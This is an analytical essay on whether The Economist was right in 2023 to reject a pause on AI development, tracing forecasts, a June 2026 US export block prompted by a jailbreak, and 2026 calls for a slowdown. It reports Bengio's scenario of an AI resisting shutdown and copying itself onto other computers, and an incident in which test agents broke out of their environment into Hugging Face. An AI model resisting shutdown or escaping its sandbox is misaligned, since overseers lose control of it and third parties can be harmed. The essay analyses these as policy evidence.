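That July The Economist also ran a guest essay by Bengio, who argued that the risk of catastrophe was real enough to require immediate action. On 25 July Bengio (2023) told a Senate subcommittee that he and other leading scientists now thought AI with broadly human abilities could arrive within two decades, and possibly within a few years. They had previously expected it to take decades or even centuries.

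In his September essay, which cited two contrasting views from The Economist, Bengio explained how people might lose control of an AI whose goals differ even slightly from its makers'. Staying switched on helps with almost any goal, so the system may come to resist being shut down. It could then copy itself onto other computers, as a virus does, and look for electricity and other resources. He thought regulation would help but would never work perfectly, because some countries would have weak rules and some people would ignore them.

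Bengio proposed a network of non-profit laboratories in several democracies, funded mainly by governments but independent of them, to build AI systems that would defend against rogue ones. This resembles the leader's proposal for a research body modelled on CERN, except that Bengio wanted much of the work kept secret. The plan is risky because the defensive systems would have to be cleverer than the ones they were fighting, and Bengio admitted that nobody knew how to guarantee that any such system was safe.

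He is less convincing when he calls even the tiniest probability of a major catastrophe unacceptable, because that standard, if applied consistently, would rule out a great deal of ordinary biology. His better point is that disagreement among well-informed people is a sign of uncertainty, and that this is reason enough for more research when the stakes are so high. The superforecasters' spending choices fit that view rather well.

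### How the forecasts turned out

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI, superforecasters by more. Across three standard tests of language models and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

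Green technology, by contrast, progressed more slowly than both groups had forecast. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. The experts had predicted faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, so they were more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both did worse than a simple program that extended existing trends.

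The institute had hoped that accuracy on the early questions would show whose long-range fears to trust, but it found no significant correlation between short-term accuracy and level of worry. The April leader had invited readers to prefer the superforecasters' number because of their record, and this result weakens the case for doing so. It doesn't show that the experts were right about extinction, since predicting a test score is a very different task.

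The superforecasters' wrong predictions are relevant to when human-replacing AI might arrive. In 2022 they thought it unlikely by 2070, and their forecasts for the steps towards it had already proved too slow. Going by the group's own answers, superforecasters who now expect it by 2070 should put the chance of extinction this century nearer 1% than 0.2%.

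## After 2023: later calls to slow AI and how the verdict held up

The six months requested in the pause letter ended in September 2023, and no leading lab had paused. Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute and organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected it to stop them. He thought, from private conversations, that many corporate leaders wanted a pause but that competition was too intense for any company to pause alone.

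Tegmark still called the letter a success. He said it had made worrying about AI socially acceptable, and pointed to the Senate hearings and the safety summit that Britain was about to host at Bletchley Park. The letter was not the only cause, since GPT-4 and the extinction statement came out in the same few months. Tegmark had also changed the order of his demands. In March he wanted the labs to stop first and write safety standards during the pause. By September he wanted governments and companies to agree on standards first, which would "naturally cause the pause" because stronger models would have to wait until they met them.

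### The race in 2025

In July 2025 The Economist devoted much of an issue to superintelligence, and its account of the race sounded a lot like Tegmark's. The newsletter introducing the issue drew on conversations with leading AI developers. Many were privately nervous about the risks, but none felt able to slow down, and everyone seemed, in the newsletter writer's words, "trapped in a race dynamic that prioritises speed over safety". The newsletter was one person's letter to subscribers and recommended no policy, and its writer was also rather excited about the possibility of explosive economic growth.

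The Economist's briefing on the risks, *Artificially incautious*, explains why the race is hard to leave. Each company believes that its rivals would carry on if it stopped, and that whoever first builds a superintelligent system will collect most of the benefits. A company that stopped alone would therefore give up its chance at those benefits without making anyone safer. The same reasoning discourages safety measures that make a model slower or more expensive, because a less careful rival might then be the first to build a system that needs them. Governments reasoned the same way. Donald Trump had just promised to do "whatever it takes" for America to lead in AI, and China showed little sign of slowing down.

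The briefing did not return to the question of a pause, but it reported a new study that cast doubt on the April 2023 leader's use of forecasters' lower estimates to discount the experts' fears. The median forecaster in the study thought AI would match a top team of virologists in 2034, and the median biologist said 2030. When the researchers tested OpenAI's o3 model, it already did.

### Blocking two models

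In June 2026 the American government showed that it could take a powerful model off the market. On 12 June it imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two new models from Anthropic. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #173*, officials cited a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safety restrictions, reported to them by Amazon. They had called Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who tried to explain why he saw no need to shut the model down.

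The restriction on Fable at first covered only non-Americans, but Anthropic decided it could comply only by blocking everyone. The Commerce Department lifted the ban on 30 June, after the company changed its safety protections, and the models were available again the next day.

The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* appeared within days. Like the newspaper's leaders, the article is unsigned and tells governments what to do, but the reprint in The Nightly, an Australian news outlet, doesn't label it as one. It called Washington's efforts "a mess" but accepted the aim of regulating AI before a catastrophe. It argued that a permanent block would not work because China's best models were only months behind and most were open-weight, meaning that anyone could download and alter them. Chinese labs had fewer chips, and American labs were making it harder to train rival models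 on the outputs of American ones. The Economist thought these obstacles would delay Chinese labs by a year at most.

It also thought a permanent block would be undesirable. If regulators held back several generations of models, the few people with access would gain great power, and the public would face a sudden jump in capability when the models finally came out. This is a good objection to stopping releases while training continues, but a much weaker one to pausing training, which would keep unreleased models from getting further ahead of public ones. The point about China applies to both policies.

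The Economist wanted to formalise the emerging practice of having evaluators test a model and giving trusted institutions access before everybody else. Elected politicians would decide how much risk to accept and leave the technical work to industry bodies under government supervision, as in finance and electric power. In April 2023 the paper had asked for disclosure and inspections but had not proposed a check before release. By July 2026 it accepted such a check, which brought it closer to the certificate that the Future of Life Institute had wanted. It did so partly out of resignation, since it said that America had started licensing releases and was unlikely to stop.

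### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

Later that July, employees of the AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 people signed it, including some senior executives. Nobody at OpenAI had signed the pause letter three years earlier.

The new statement, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reprinted, did not ask anyone to stop at once. Its signatories wanted Washington to support an international effort to build technical and political tools for slowing the whole field, which they said did not exist. The statement warned that AI companies might be close to automating their own research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. Society might therefore need "the option to buy time".

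Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the standard name for the problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that neither raced. Promises to slow down don't solve this because each side gains by breaking its own, but an agreement with inspections and penalties might.

On 12 September Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for a global slowdown, days after an Anthropic employee had quit over safety. He wanted to slow improvements in AI's abilities so that work on preventing its risks could catch up. He also wanted independent auditors to check the companies, and countries to cooperate on rules. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reported that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis quickly agreed on social media. *Dario Amodei appelle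 à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026) asked whether Amodei was changing his doctrine.

Amodei wanted the companies to keep improving their models, but more slowly, and expected that progress would "still seem fast". He was asking for less than the 2023 letter, which had called for a halt in training.

Others doubted the motives behind the calls for a slowdown or their chances of success. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) asked whether the labs wanted safety or a "strategic retreat". China called the appeal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. An expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought a deal could be harder to negotiate than the Cold War nuclear treaties.

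The Economist took up the question in a podcast, *The end of the world is AI?*, on 16 September. According to the published notes, a correspondent analyses whether a pause is "possible or feasible", but the notes give no verdict. A correspondent's analysis would not commit the paper to a position in any case. Nor would *Humanity isn't ready for the coming intelligence explosion*, which The Economist published in June as a guest essay in By Invitation, although the title sounds like an editorial. Readers discussing the essay on the website frontpage disagreed about whether AI companies' founders gain or lose by warning about AI.

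### The leap from 2023's technology

In its April 2023 leader, The Economist objected that the disaster scenarios required guesswork and a leap from the technology of the day. Part of that leap has since happened. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Some of them broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) reports that in August the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described how the agents had coordinated these unauthorised missions.

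In its 2023 leader, The Economist had accepted that an AI might do harm without evil intent. The incident was an example, and it involved agents working together. It also weakens the leader's argument that people could deny resources to a rogue AI, because they can do so only once they know it has got out.

The agents were still a long way from threatening humanity. OpenAI had set them a hacking task, so it was not surprising that they tried to hack. Thompson also describes tens of thousands of messages in which the agents explained what they were doing. Agents that kept quiet would have been much harder to investigate. The break-in is good evidence that developers can temporarily lose control of their systems, but weak evidence about the risk of extinction.

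### Musk's interest

The leader was right about Musk's plans. The briefing *Artificially incautious* points out that Musk launched the chatbot Grok just months after calling for a moratorium.

It is harder to say what this proves about a pause. By September 2026 Musk had a large AI business of his own to slow down, yet he backed Amodei's call, as did Altman and Hassabis. One man's wish to hold back his rivals explains very little of this agreement, because their companies were in such different positions. Each could still have had a selfish motive, since a pause gives a company that has fallen behind time to catch up and may let one that is ahead keep its lead. Posting support on social media also takes almost no effort, so their agreement is only modest evidence that they would actually slow down.

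### Enforcing a pause

A release is fairly easy to stop. Anthropic is an American company, the government already had export controls it could use, and anyone could check that the models were gone by trying to log in. The June order shows that "unenforceable" was too sweeping, since a government can stop a release by a company on its own territory.

But the order only cut off access to two finished models. To verify a halt in training, inspectors would have to find large collections of advanced chips and work out what each was doing. From outside, a data centre training a new model can look much like one answering customers' questions. A lab might also split a training run among several sites. Better methods let developers get a stronger model from the same amount of computing, so a fixed limit on computing would gradually become too loose. If a lab secretly trained a model, its customers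 would notice nothing until the model was released, which might never happen.

A deal between countries also requires each government's consent. The US government can order Anthropic to withdraw a model, but it has no power to make a Chinese lab admit inspectors. Each government would need to see enough of the other's data centres to trust the deal, without revealing its own commercial or military secrets. And once a lab has published an open-weight model, nobody can recall all the copies.

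The record mostly supports The Economist on this point. If the employees were right that the tools for a slowdown did not exist in July 2026, those tools certainly did not exist in April 2023.

### Was the verdict right for its time?

There is a good case that the leader was right to reject a pause. A six-month pause would have ended in the autumn of 2023, long before anyone had agents like those that attacked Hugging Face. Researchers would have spent the time studying models of GPT-4's generation, which might have taught them little about later ones. A voluntary promise would have bound the labs no more than signing the letter bound Musk, and any lab that kept it would have lost ground to those that didn't. Tegmark himself did not expect the labs to stop. The hearings and the summit went ahead anyway, so the world got some of the letter's benefits without the drawbacks of a delay. The leader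 had also rejected a pause only for the time being, leaving governments free to tighten the rules. Even Amodei, who had far more alarming evidence, asked in September 2026 for slower progress rather than a halt, and the auditors he wanted resemble the leader's inspectors.

The case against the verdict is that waiting made the problem harder. In 2023 the request affected only a few companies. By July 2025 Altman was planning to spend $500bn in America alone, and a year later Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones. The leader's plan relied on governments to adapt the rules as the danger grew, yet in July 2026 The Economist complained that Washington seemed to "make up rules on the fly". The absence of a calamity proves little, because hardly anyone had predicted one so soon, not even the AI experts in the forecasting tournament. The leader never defined the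 "plausible evidence" it wanted before the strongest measures, so it gave governments no clear point at which to act, even after the break-in and the warnings from the companies' own bosses.

The first case is stronger on the pause the letter requested, and the second on what governments should have done instead. The Economist treated the lack of enforcement as a reason to drop the idea, but it could also have been a reason to start developing ways to enforce a pause. In 2023, governments could have begun counting chips and learning to verify training runs without stopping any of them. Nobody knows whether three years would have been enough, or whether China would have cooperated.
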